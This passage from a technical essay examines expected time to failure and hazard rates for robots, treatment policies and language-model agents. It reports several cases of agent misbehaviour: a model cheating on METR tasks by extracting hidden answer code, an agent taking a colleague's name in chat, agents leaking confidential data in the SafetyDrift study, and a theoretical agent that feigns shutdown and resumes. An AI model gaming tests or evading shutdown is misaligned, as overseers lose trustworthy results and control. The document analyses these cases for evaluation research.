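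Simulated tests often draw a new friction or mass for each episode and keep it until the episode ends, as in the top row. A robot that walks outdoors all winter is closer to one of the rows below. The test could therefore include the right conditions in the right proportions and still overstate the expected time to failure by a large factor.

Mixing easy and hard runs also makes the hazard rate appear to drop. With one surface per run, 5% of the robots fail at the first step. The hazard rate among the survivors is about 0.06% per step after 50 steps and about 0.01% after 100. No robot has become safer, but most of those on ice have already fallen, so nearly all the survivors are on dry ground. The second-largest eigenvalue describes only these survivors and gives an expected time to failure of 10,000 steps.

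A robot that has survived 100 steps is reliable as long as the ground cannot change. If ice can still form, a tester who has only the combined record might wrongly conclude that the robot is reliable. Repeated runs in the same condition can show whether the hazard really falls with time. This check also matters for language-model agents, whose tasks vary greatly in difficulty.

### When the speed of change causes failure

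Some systems can survive in every environment they meet but fail if the environment changes too quickly. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. *Hopf bifurcations in fast/slow systems with rate-dependent tipping* (2016) describes it as happening when a parameter varies too fast for the system's state to follow its moving resting point. Often there is a critical rate above which the system can't keep up.

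In the earlier linear system, for example, the state returns to a resting point at a speed of $k$ times its distance from that point, and the system fails when the distance reaches $a$. The resting point may itself move at a constant speed $r$, as a standing robot's balance point does when the platform under it tilts. Without noise, the state then falls behind until it moves at the same speed, at a distance of $r/k$. The system fails if this lag exceeds $a$, so the critical rate is $ka$. If the resting point stopped before the lag reached $a$, the state would settle there, wherever that was, and the system would never fail.

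With noise, even a change well below the critical rate shortens the expected time to failure. When $k = a = 1$ and the noise strength is 0.25, the expected time is 2.0 million for any fixed resting point. If the resting point moves at a tenth of the critical rate, the system lags by a tenth of the distance to the edge, and the expected time drops to about 220,000, just as it did under a constant force. Testing the system with the resting point fixed at a series of positions would not reveal this ninefold reduction.

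A linear model can greatly overestimate the critical rate. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) analyses a nonlinear system that can be written as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = r .$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the system rests at $x = -\lambda - \sqrt{\mu}$ and runs away if a disturbance pushes it above $-\lambda + \sqrt{\mu}$. If the system starts at rest, the critical rate is $\mu$. A linear model fitted at the resting point gives $4\mu$ because it ignores how the pull towards that point weakens with distance. Failure can also be slow to appear. With $\mu = 1$, a system that starts at rest crosses the threshold after about 1.6 time units at twice the critical rate, but after about 29 at 1% above it, so it might appear to be keeping up in a short test at the lower rate.

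Tipping also depends on how far the environment moves. In the linear example, no speed can cause failure if the resting point moves by less than $a$ in total. For systems with several resting states, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) compares tipping to a landscape that shifts so quickly that the system, still where it was, ends up in a different valley. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) gives a test for this: under certain conditions, some pattern of change causes tipping if the resting point's position at one time later falls in the valley of a different resting state.

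*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) shows that when a system fails to track its moving resting point, making the environment change even faster can sometimes restore tracking. It also describes systems that leave this point for a while and eventually return to it. For expected time to failure, such an excursion counts as a failure if it leaves the safe region, since regaining balance later does not undo a robot's fall.

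Changes in the environment usually start and stop, while random noise continues throughout. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) considers this combination for a parameter that ramps from one value to another. The critical rate depends on both the ramp's sharpness and its greatest speed. A realistic test therefore has to change the conditions during a run, at the speeds and by the amounts expected in use.

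### Fixed policies under changing conditions

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of simulated environments whose parameters change during an episode. One test used CartPole, with agents trained on a pole of mass 0.1. In one version, the mass jumped to 1.0 after the first step, and in the other it grew by 0.1 at every step. Nobody told the agents about the change, and runs stopped after 2,500 steps.

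| Method | Average steps after one jump | Average steps under continuous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, a learned policy without planning | 136 | 96 |
| Tree search, which plans with a model | 601 | 149 |
| AlphaZero, which combines a learned network with search | 441 | 251 |

Tree search lasted longest after a single jump, but AlphaZero lasted longest when the same parameter grew continuously in the same environment, so the ranking depended on how the parameter changed. It is hard to judge the effect of speed alone from these results, because the growing mass passed 1.0 after nine steps and was nearly 10 by the time the average Q-learning run ended. The published tables also lack scores with an unchanged pole, so they do not show how much the changes shortened each method's runs.

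When the pole grew continuously heavier, giving tree search an up-to-date model raised its average from 149 steps to 703. AlphaZero's average fell from 251 to 204 with an up-to-date model, perhaps because its network had still been trained on the lighter pole.

A medical simulation compares fixed and changing conditions more closely. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that decide each month whether a prostate cancer patient should take the drug abiraterone. Breaks in treatment can help because cells that respond to the drug hold back resistant ones by competing with them. A run fails when the tumour reaches 120% of its original size.

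The researchers set two parameters, the strength of this competition and the speed of growth, in three ways. They kept both fixed, redrew them at random each month from 32 pairs of values, or let a trained adversary pick the pair each month. They also trained a robust policy against an adversary that chose the pair in half of all months. The table gives the average number of months to failure.

| Disease parameters | Ordinary learned policy | Robust policy | Continuous treatment |
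|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50.4 | 48.5 | 15.8 |
| Redrawn each month | 45.7 | about 53 | 16.1 |
| Chosen by an adversary each month | 17.5 | 25.1 | 12.7 |

Random changes shortened the ordinary policy's time to failure by nearly five months, even though the new values were slightly more favourable on average. The robust policy and continuous treatment both did better under the same changes. The ordinary policy had evidently adapted too closely to the one pair of values it was trained on.

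These averages are restricted means because every run stopped at 65 months. With fixed parameters, 61.5% of simulated patients on the ordinary policy reached that limit, so the policy's full expected time to failure would be longer. The true loss from changing conditions may therefore be larger than the table shows.

Changing the disease's parameters also reversed the ranking of two simpler treatments. A clinical rule that pauses the drug when a blood marker halves, and resumes it when the marker returns to its original level, lasted 29.6 months with fixed parameters, nearly twice as long as continuous treatment. Against the adversary, which changes the disease in the worst way, the rule lasted 11.7 months, one month less than continuous treatment.

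### Policies that keep learning

A policy that keeps learning changes its own transition probabilities, even in a fixed environment. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) treats it like any other policy with memory, by including the memory in the state. The usual recursion then applies.

This works in theory but rarely helps with a calculation. For a neural network, the memory includes every weight that training can change, which is far too many variables for a mesh. The system may also never settle while learning continues, so a constant hazard rate would describe it poorly.

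Learning that works well can make the expected time useless as a summary. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.001 and halves every 200 steps, the reverse of the earlier drift. The chance of ever failing is then only about 25%. Since the other three-quarters of runs never fail, the expected time is infinite, just as it would be for a policy that never fails.

In a changing environment, the agent also has to discard what it learned about earlier conditions. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) describes such an agent as chasing a moving target. If the environment changes faster than the agent learns, the agent can fall behind, much as a system's state falls behind its moving resting point.

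Researchers have tested several ways to adapt a policy as its environment changes. *GB-DQN* (2025) adds corrections to the policy's value estimates instead of relearning them from the start. In tests that included a disturbed Hopper and CartPole with varying gravity and pole length, the paper reports that this was more robust than periodic resets or training only on recent data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses resets and recent data for systems whose parameters gradually decay. It leaves abrupt and cyclic changes, and the automatic choice of how much old data to keep, to future work.

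*Tracking Drift* (2026) covers abrupt, linear and periodic changes. For abrupt changes, it multiplied simulated robots' body mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and their joint friction by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The experimenters chose changes that were clearly visible but still allowed stable learning. This is sensible for comparing learning methods, but it provides little evidence about changes severe enough to make learning break down.

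This research usually measures reward or dynamic regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the environment at each moment. Neither measures time to failure. An agent that falls once and then learns quickly may have low regret over many episodes, but a physical robot's first fall may end the run.

### Small changes with large effects

Gunter and colleagues prove that a change in the environment, however small, can have a large effect on the expected time. They study how long an AI agent takes to reach a safe set of states, such as those in which it has shut down, so here a longer time is worse. They measure the difference between two decision processes by comparing the rewards and likely futures of their states.

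Their counterexample starts with a process in which every near-optimal policy soon shuts down. They add a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that the agent earns a tiny reward $\delta$ there and can leave with probability $\delta$ at each step. Every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state instead. The change can be arbitrarily small by their measure, but the expected time to shut down becomes infinite. The agent appears to shut down, waits for about $1/\delta$ steps on average and then resumes.

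The jump cannot happen if the safe states are clearly different from all others. If policies within some margin of the best one originally took at most $N$ steps on average to reach the safe states, then after a sufficiently small change, policies within half that margin take at most $N+1$. Gunter and colleagues warn that "sufficiently small" may mean extremely small, so the theorem may not cover the changes an engineer cares about.

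A small change can also make an infinite expected time to failure finite, for example by giving a system that never failed a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step.

The total change in an environment is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on failure times. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a common measure of total change, the variation budget, which adds up the changes in transition probabilities and rewards from one episode to the next. In the earlier three-state system, a change of 0.001 at the centre shortened the expected time to failure far more than a change of 0.01 at the edge, where the system spends little time.

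### Repairs and their limits

The simplest repair is to replace the single number with a survival function that depends on the system's age. If $h(u)$ is the hazard rate at age $u$, then

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \big(1-h(u)\big).$$

An engineer can read from this curve the chance that a robot will last through its planned service life, but only if the tests cover every age in that period. For the wearing robot, another thousand 100-step runs on new machines would not help, but testing machines that had already walked 400 steps would show four times the initial hazard. Even that test could underestimate the hazard, because machines that last that long may have been sturdier from the start.

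When conditions vary, a tester can estimate a hazard rate for each and combine them with the pattern of changes expected in use, as in the example of dry ground and ice. The tester can then predict the expected time to failure in a place with different weather. This requires enough data from each condition. If ice covers 1% of the test route, 300,000 steps of testing include only 3,000 on ice, and a test with no failures on ice would show only that the expected time there is at least 1,000 steps. The calculation also assumes that the hazard depends only on the current condition, so it misses failures caused by the change from one condition to another.

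Another option is to estimate the hazard from recent data only. The window length is a compromise, because a short window contains few failures and a long one includes outdated data. If the hazard doubles every 200 steps, a 200-step window gives an expected time 39% longer than the current hazard implies, and a 400-step window gives one 85% longer. Even the correct current hazard gives the true expected time only if the hazard stops changing.

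This compromise is harder for robust policies because they rarely fail. A window must contain about ten failures to estimate the expected time to failure within a factor of two. For a policy that lasts a million steps on average, that takes about ten million steps of recent data. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect them in 10,000 steps each, but pooling the data assumes that all the robots are changing in the same way.

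A monitor can look for signs of change before there are enough failures to count. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, tested one on 21 fixed policies for the simulated HalfCheetah robot. The monitor tracks how well observations and actions predict the next observation, and vice versa. They applied eight kinds of change, including stronger gravity, pushes and sensor noise. The monitor raised an alarm in 89.3% of trials, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that tracked reward. Its median delay was 42 windows (about 2,100 steps), compared with 184 (about 9,200 steps) for the reward monitor.

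These detection rates are hard to interpret because Hafez and colleagues did not test for false alarms on separate runs without a change. Each alarm required a reading more than three standard deviations from normal, which would happen by chance about once in 370 windows if the readings were Gaussian. Each trial had roughly 700 windows after the change. The new monitor also used four readings, giving it more chances of a false alarm than the reward monitor. HalfCheetah episodes do not end in falls, so the experiment could not show whether an alarm would come in time to prevent one.

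The most cautious fix is to report the shortest expected time to failure over a set of possible environments. If each of these stays fixed during a run, the result can be too optimistic for an environment that changes. In one of Talele and Byl's tests, the biped fell only when forward and backward pushes occurred in the same run, so the shortest expected time over fixed environments would have been infinite. Certificates that cover a range of unknown constants, such as those of Mallik and Žikelić, have the same limitation if they apply only when each constant keeps its value throughout a run.

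Letting an adversary change the environment at every step avoids this error but may be far too pessimistic. Xie and colleagues therefore also tested an adversary that chose the disease parameters in only some months. When it acted in a quarter of months, a policy trained for that frequency lasted 46.6 months and the ordinary policy lasted 39.1.

The robust policies also lasted longer than the ordinary one on a second set of 32 parameter pairs not used in training. But both sets came from the same distribution, so this does not show how the policies would perform under a kind of change the researchers had not foreseen. Policies trained against a more active adversary did best when the adversary was more active in testing, and those trained against a mild one did best when it was mild or absent. The designer therefore has to judge in advance how much the environment is likely to change.

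## Failure times of language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command or a web search. A program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next action. This loop has the same form as a robot's policy acting on its surroundings, so the same statistics apply, although it is less obvious what counts as noise, time and failure for an agent.

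### Noise and time for an agent

Much of the noise comes from the model itself, which usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Tools add more noise, because web pages change and servers time out.

In theory, a model at temperature zero always chooses the most likely word, but in practice its results still vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs, and at temperature zero one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across repeats of the same test. For another agent, the spread was larger at zero than at 0.6. A tester therefore can't use temperature as a measure of noise strength and plot expected time to failure against it, as Byl and Tedrake did with ground roughness.

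Time to failure is hard to define for a language-model agent because counting steps until the run ends can give the agent credit for waiting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, through a company chat, where to find some code. The agent gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent.

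Repeated failures can also raise the step count, and Wang and colleagues note that this can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Many researchers instead measure a task by the time a human would need for it, which doesn't depend on how the agent does the task.

### Runs that end in success

A robot in the earlier examples walks until it falls, but an agent's run can also end because the task is finished. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) model such runs as a Markov chain with two final states, success and failure, and calculate the probability that a run ends in success.

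If an agent has a 5% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of failing at each step, five in six runs succeed and the average run lasts about 17 steps. Dividing total steps by the number of failures, with finished runs treated as censored, gives an expected time to failure of 100 steps. This is how long the agent would last on average on an endless supply of similar tasks.

A model with no success state can make failure look inevitable. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks how close an agent is to a safety violation, such as emailing confidential data to an outsider. It uses five risk levels, from safe to violated, and estimates the transition probabilities from 285 of 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. Every agent in this model eventually commits a violation, because the model has no state for a finished task and a violation always remains possible.

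Of the actual runs, all 100 on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 4 of the 90 on system administration. If the administration runs had the study's average length of 8.3 steps, they produced roughly one violation per 190 steps. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even the "mild" risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. That figure may be too high, because the labels depended mostly on which tools and files the agent used. An agent that removed personal details before sending an email could still have been labelled a violator.

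The runs also violated the Markov assumption. The current risk level predicted the next one correctly 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the last three levels together. This is unsurprising, since an agent's text keeps growing and the five risk levels leave out most of it.

### A time horizon is a length of task

The best-known measure resembling a failure time for agents is the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. To estimate this, METR runs the agent on many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate.

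An agent with a two-hour horizon might complete a two-hour task in ten minutes, so the horizon is not how long the agent runs before failing. The curve also compares different tasks, so unlike an expected time to failure, it doesn't reflect when a run went wrong.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to connect time horizons with failure times. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is then

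$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. One possible reason is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole.

The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that the one-parameter curve fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, but he did not test this formally.

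Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard formula. They were about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4% and the mismatch is larger than he suggested.

### Equal medians and very different means

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This adds a shape parameter $k$:

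$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on when $k < 1$, and rises when $k > 1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model. Ord puts these estimates at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which means the hazard drops by about 24% for agents and 35% for humans each time the elapsed time doubles.

If we read this curve as a survival function, its mean is

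$$E[T] = h\,\frac{\Gamma(1+1/k)}{(\ln 2)^{1/k}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table compares three shapes with the same median of one hour.

| Shape $k$ | Success on one-minute tasks | Success on ten-hour tasks | 99% horizon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 52 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| 0.6 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 3 seconds | 2.8 hours |
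| 0.37 | 85.9% | 19.7% | 0.04 seconds | 11.3 hours |

All three agents are equally robust when measured by median time to failure. The last is about eight times as robust as the first when measured by the mean, yet it fails 14% of one-minute tasks while the first fails 1%. The agent with the shortest mean is therefore the better choice for someone with many short jobs. Ord likewise concludes that a lower $k$ is neither clearly better nor clearly worse for a fixed 50% horizon.

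The long means depend on rare successes on very long tasks. With $k = 0.37$, about 70% of the 11.3-hour mean comes from the part of the curve beyond ten hours, where a test may have few tasks. The Weibull formula also can't be taken literally for very short tasks, since it gives a 99% horizon of 0.04 seconds, which has no practical meaning.

METR's own curve has a different formula,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

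and fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, according to Ord. Near the median the two are similar, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. The mean is even less certain, because METR's curve has an infinite mean whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted this curve to two public releases of METR's data. For GPT-5, the older release gives a $\beta$ of 1.11, which makes the mean about nine times the median. The newer release gives 0.79, which makes the mean infinite, although the median only about doubled, from 121 to 241 minutes. The data are good enough to estimate the median but not to determine whether the mean is finite.

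### What repeated runs reveal

The hazard can fall across a set of tasks without falling within any of them, because mixing easy and hard cases can produce the same curve, as with robots on ice and dry ground. Ord warned of this in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that if each task has its own difficulty and a Weibull hazard of shape $k$, a METR curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with every $k$ from $\beta$ upwards. A slope of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks on which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

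Running the same task twice supplies the missing information. Let $Z$ be the difficulty of a task and $s$ a fixed time scale, so that the chance of success is $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k}.$$

Succeeding twice on a task of length $t$ is therefore as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult task of length $2^{1/k}t$. This still holds after averaging over tasks if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

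An agent with a one-hour horizon and a constant hazard succeeds twice in a row half the time on 30-minute tasks. The task length for the same success rate is 19 minutes with $k = 0.6$ and 42 minutes with $k = 2$. If two runs of a task nearly always have the same result, most of the variation comes from differences between tasks, and the overall curve is weak evidence of how risk changes during a task.

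Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks. For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimate implies that two runs would both succeed half the time on tasks of about 100 minutes, whereas a constant hazard would give about 60. For all five of the strongest models in that release, the 95% intervals pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

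The results from the newer release are less clear. Three of the five strong models with enough data showed a rising hazard in the same comparison. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising hazard.

The method also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm. If a shared fault makes several runs fail together, they agree more often than independent runs would, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing different batches removes only the effect of faults confined to one batch. Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Otherwise, a $k$ above 1 may mean only that the difficulty of tasks for an agent grows faster than the time they take a human.

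Zhao's results weaken the evidence for a falling hazard but give less support to a rising one. Running the same task repeatedly at several lengths could settle the question. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that partly does this, with families of tasks that require more and more steps.

### Studies that vary or record the number of steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps in four kinds of artificial task, using nine models and 10,664 runs. A constant hazard implies that the success rate declines geometrically with the number of steps, and this curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

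Mittal nevertheless concludes that the hazard rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This accuracy appears to include steps after the first error, so it is not a hazard rate and can fall even when the hazard is constant. For example, if an agent has a constant 5% chance of a first error at each step and gets every later step wrong, its average accuracy over a 15-step run falls from 0.86 in the first third to 0.51 in the last.

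Better evidence comes from one of the tasks, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one at a time. If the hazard is constant, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at 8.

| Model | Success at 4 steps | At 8 steps | At 16 steps | Prediction for 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
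| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Three of these four models did much worse at 16 steps than a constant hazard predicts. The scores look like fractions of about 15 runs, so each is imprecise. One small model improved from 7% at 4 steps to 33% at 16, which can't happen if longer runs only add chances to fail.

Mittal also tested whether the amount of text caused the decline in success. On the other three tasks, shortening the text the model could see made success decline faster with task length, so simply cutting an agent's history may shorten its time to failure. Mittal's projections for real work are less convincing because they give a 42% success rate at 8 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

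Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also report that success declines faster than it would under a constant hazard. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, which they divided into four groups by how long a human would need. With a standard agent loop, the average success rates were as follows.

| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% |
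| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% |
| Over 2 hours | 52% |

Measured in human time, this decline is far slower than a constant hazard predicts. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes 76% of five-minute tasks would complete only 0.1% of two-hour tasks. Khanal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they measure task length in agent steps and assume that tasks in the third group take about four times as many steps as those in the first. Even by that measure, their table shows only two of the ten models doing worse than predicted in the third group.

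Whether task length is measured in human minutes or agent steps matters most for document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, average scores with partial credit fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents, but from 0.90 to 0.44 for software. An agent can therefore have a falling hazard per human minute and a constant or rising hazard per step on the same set of tasks.

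Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded when each run failed in a task adapted from a well-known test of self-control in children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting to receive two at the end. Taking the marshmallow early counted as failure, and runs that lasted all 20 steps were censored.

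Across 84,540 runs of eight models, about 6% failed at the first step and 82% lasted to the end. The paper reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. This seems slightly too low for a limit of 20 steps, because the runs that lasted to the end would alone contribute 16.5.

The pooled hazard was high at the first step and low afterwards, but individual models differed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly constant hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both early and late peaks. Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of failure at each step by 8.65. The pooled hazard combines eight models and 64 sets of instructions, so mixing agents with different hazards may explain part of its decline.

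These studies disagree partly because they measure different events. Taking a marshmallow is immediate and final. A wrong step in Mittal's tasks may spoil everything after it, while an agent on a METR task can notice a mistake and repair it before anyone checks the result. Repairing mistakes could make the hazard fall over time, and compounding errors could make it rise. Many models in the step-by-step studies are also small or old by late-2026 standards, so their hazard shapes may not hold for the strongest agents.

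The time of failure also depends on whether it means the original mistake or its visible result. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the original mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that mistake and the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Measuring time to the visible failure can therefore greatly overstate how long an agent worked before going wrong. Because the study includes only failed runs, it can't show that agents are most at risk early on.

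### When cheating counts as failure

An agent can also produce the required result in a forbidden way. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

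The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which exceeds the eightfold difference in means between the three Weibull shapes. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

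Discarding attempts in which a model cheated may bias the estimate. A model may well cheat most on tasks that it can't solve honestly, so dropping those runs would remove likely failures, just as an operator who catches a robot whenever it wobbles keeps likely falls out of the data. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

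Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the safe region includes only permitted behaviour, but it may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It also gives the same score to an agent that breaks the rules in the first minute and one that works honestly for hours and gets the answer wrong. To measure how long an agent keeps to the rules, a tester would have to record when the agent first breaks them in each run and estimate that time separately. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the estimate would apply only to the instructions used in the test.

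## How it compares with other measures of robustness

Researchers who train controllers rarely report an expected time to failure, and the measures they use instead can rank the same controllers differently. The following example uses three versions of the earlier linear system, in which feedback pulls $x$ back towards zero at a speed of $kx$ and the system fails when $x$ reaches $a$ or $-a$. The noise strength is 0.5. The reward at each moment is $-x^2$, so a controller scores best by keeping $x$ close to zero.

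| Measure | Strong feedback ($k=4$, $a=0.75$) | Medium feedback ($k=1$, $a=2$) | Weak feedback ($k=0.2$, $a=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time to failure | 640 | 2.0 million | 2,400 |
| Average reward | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| Chance of failing within 100 time units | 14% | 0.005% | 4% |
| Width of the basin of attraction | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest sudden shove survived | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest steady push survived | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |

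The medium controller lasts more than 800 times as long as either of the others, but it comes first in only one other row, the chance of failing within 100 time units. When the noise is weak, the expected time to failure depends mainly on $ka^2$. For a given noise strength, the average reward depends only on $k$. The basin of attraction and the largest shove depend only on $a$, and the largest steady push is $ka$.

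### Average reward under added noise

In reinforcement learning, the usual test of robustness is to add noise to a trained policy's observations or actions and average the reward. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) uses this test on six simulated locomotion tasks. It compares TERL, a new method that rewards predictable actions, with several others, each trained 20 times per task. With Gaussian noise of strength 0.30 on the actions, TERL's average reward, as a fraction of the best method's reward on each task, was 0.89. The average for RPC, an earlier method, was 0.56.

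Under noise, RPC kept 90.7% of its noise-free reward and TERL kept 90.1%, so most of the gap between their rewards was already there without noise. Which method is better depends on whether a tester compares the rewards themselves or the shares retained.

Neither figure shows how often the robots fell. In five of the six tasks, every test run had the same length, so a robot that fell could get up and go on earning reward. A fall followed by a quick recovery might reduce its total reward less than a limp that never led to a fall. Scoring by reward suits tasks in which falls are harmless.

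Even when a fall ends the run, a walker that tends to fall sooner can score higher on average if it is faster. Suppose a fast walker earns 2 points per step and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step, while a slow one earns 1 point per step and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the fast walker averages 1,264 points and the slow one 952, although the slow one's expected time to failure is ten times as long.

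Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, applied five disturbances at once to a standard set of simulated movement tasks, including noise, altered gravity and sudden changes in velocity. An existing planner's average reward fell 25%, from 820 to 616, while that of a small network trained to imitate the planner fell 35%, from 623 to 405. The planner was evidently more robust, but the averages do not show how much of either loss came from outright failures and how much from slower or clumsier movement.

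### Failure within a fixed period

If the hazard is constant, a policy with expected time to failure $M$ has a probability of about $1-e^{-K/M}$ of failing within $K$ steps. This probability falls as $M$ rises, so ranking policies by either measure gives the same order of robustness.

Expected time to failure and the failure rate on a task of fixed length can give different rankings when the hazard, the chance of failing at each step, changes over time. A robot whose battery runs out after exactly 1,000 steps has half the expected time to failure of a robot with a constant hazard of 1 in 2,000. On a 500-step task, however, the battery robot never fails, while the other fails 22% of the time. On a 1,500-step task, the battery robot always fails and the other fails 53% of the time.

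For a task of known length, the failure probability is the better measure. It gives the chance that the policy fails before the task ends, and a tester can estimate it without guessing what happens afterward. The expected time to failure is more useful when nobody knows in advance how long the system will run, or when someone will repair it after each failure and wants to know how often repairs will be needed.

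### Size of the basin of attraction

The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system without noise settles into its normal behaviour. Byl and Tedrake mapped it for two unpowered compass walkers on a 4° slope. One walker had legs that were each more than three times as heavy as the hip and were 25° apart at each landing. In the other, each leg had the same mass as the hip, and the legs landed 33° apart.

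When the slope varied with a standard deviation of 0.5°, the walker with the heavier legs lasted about 180,000 steps and the other about 20. The weaker walker also had the narrower basin of attraction, so it is less robust by both measures. But the basins look far more alike than one would expect from a 9,000-fold difference in steps. Byl and Tedrake compared the basins by eye, using a two-dimensional slice of each, and did not calculate their sizes.

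Ranking controllers by basin size alone can also give the wrong order. The weak-feedback controller in the table has the widest basin, but it returns to rest so slowly that noise carries it to the edge about 800 times sooner than the medium controller. For a robot, the calculated basin size also depends on how the tester scales angles against speeds, and it includes directions in which the noise may never push.

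The basin of attraction shows which bad starting states the system can recover from, which a single expected time to failure leaves out. Byl and Tedrake wanted controllers to have both a long time to failure and quick convergence from a large set of starting states.

### Largest disturbance survived

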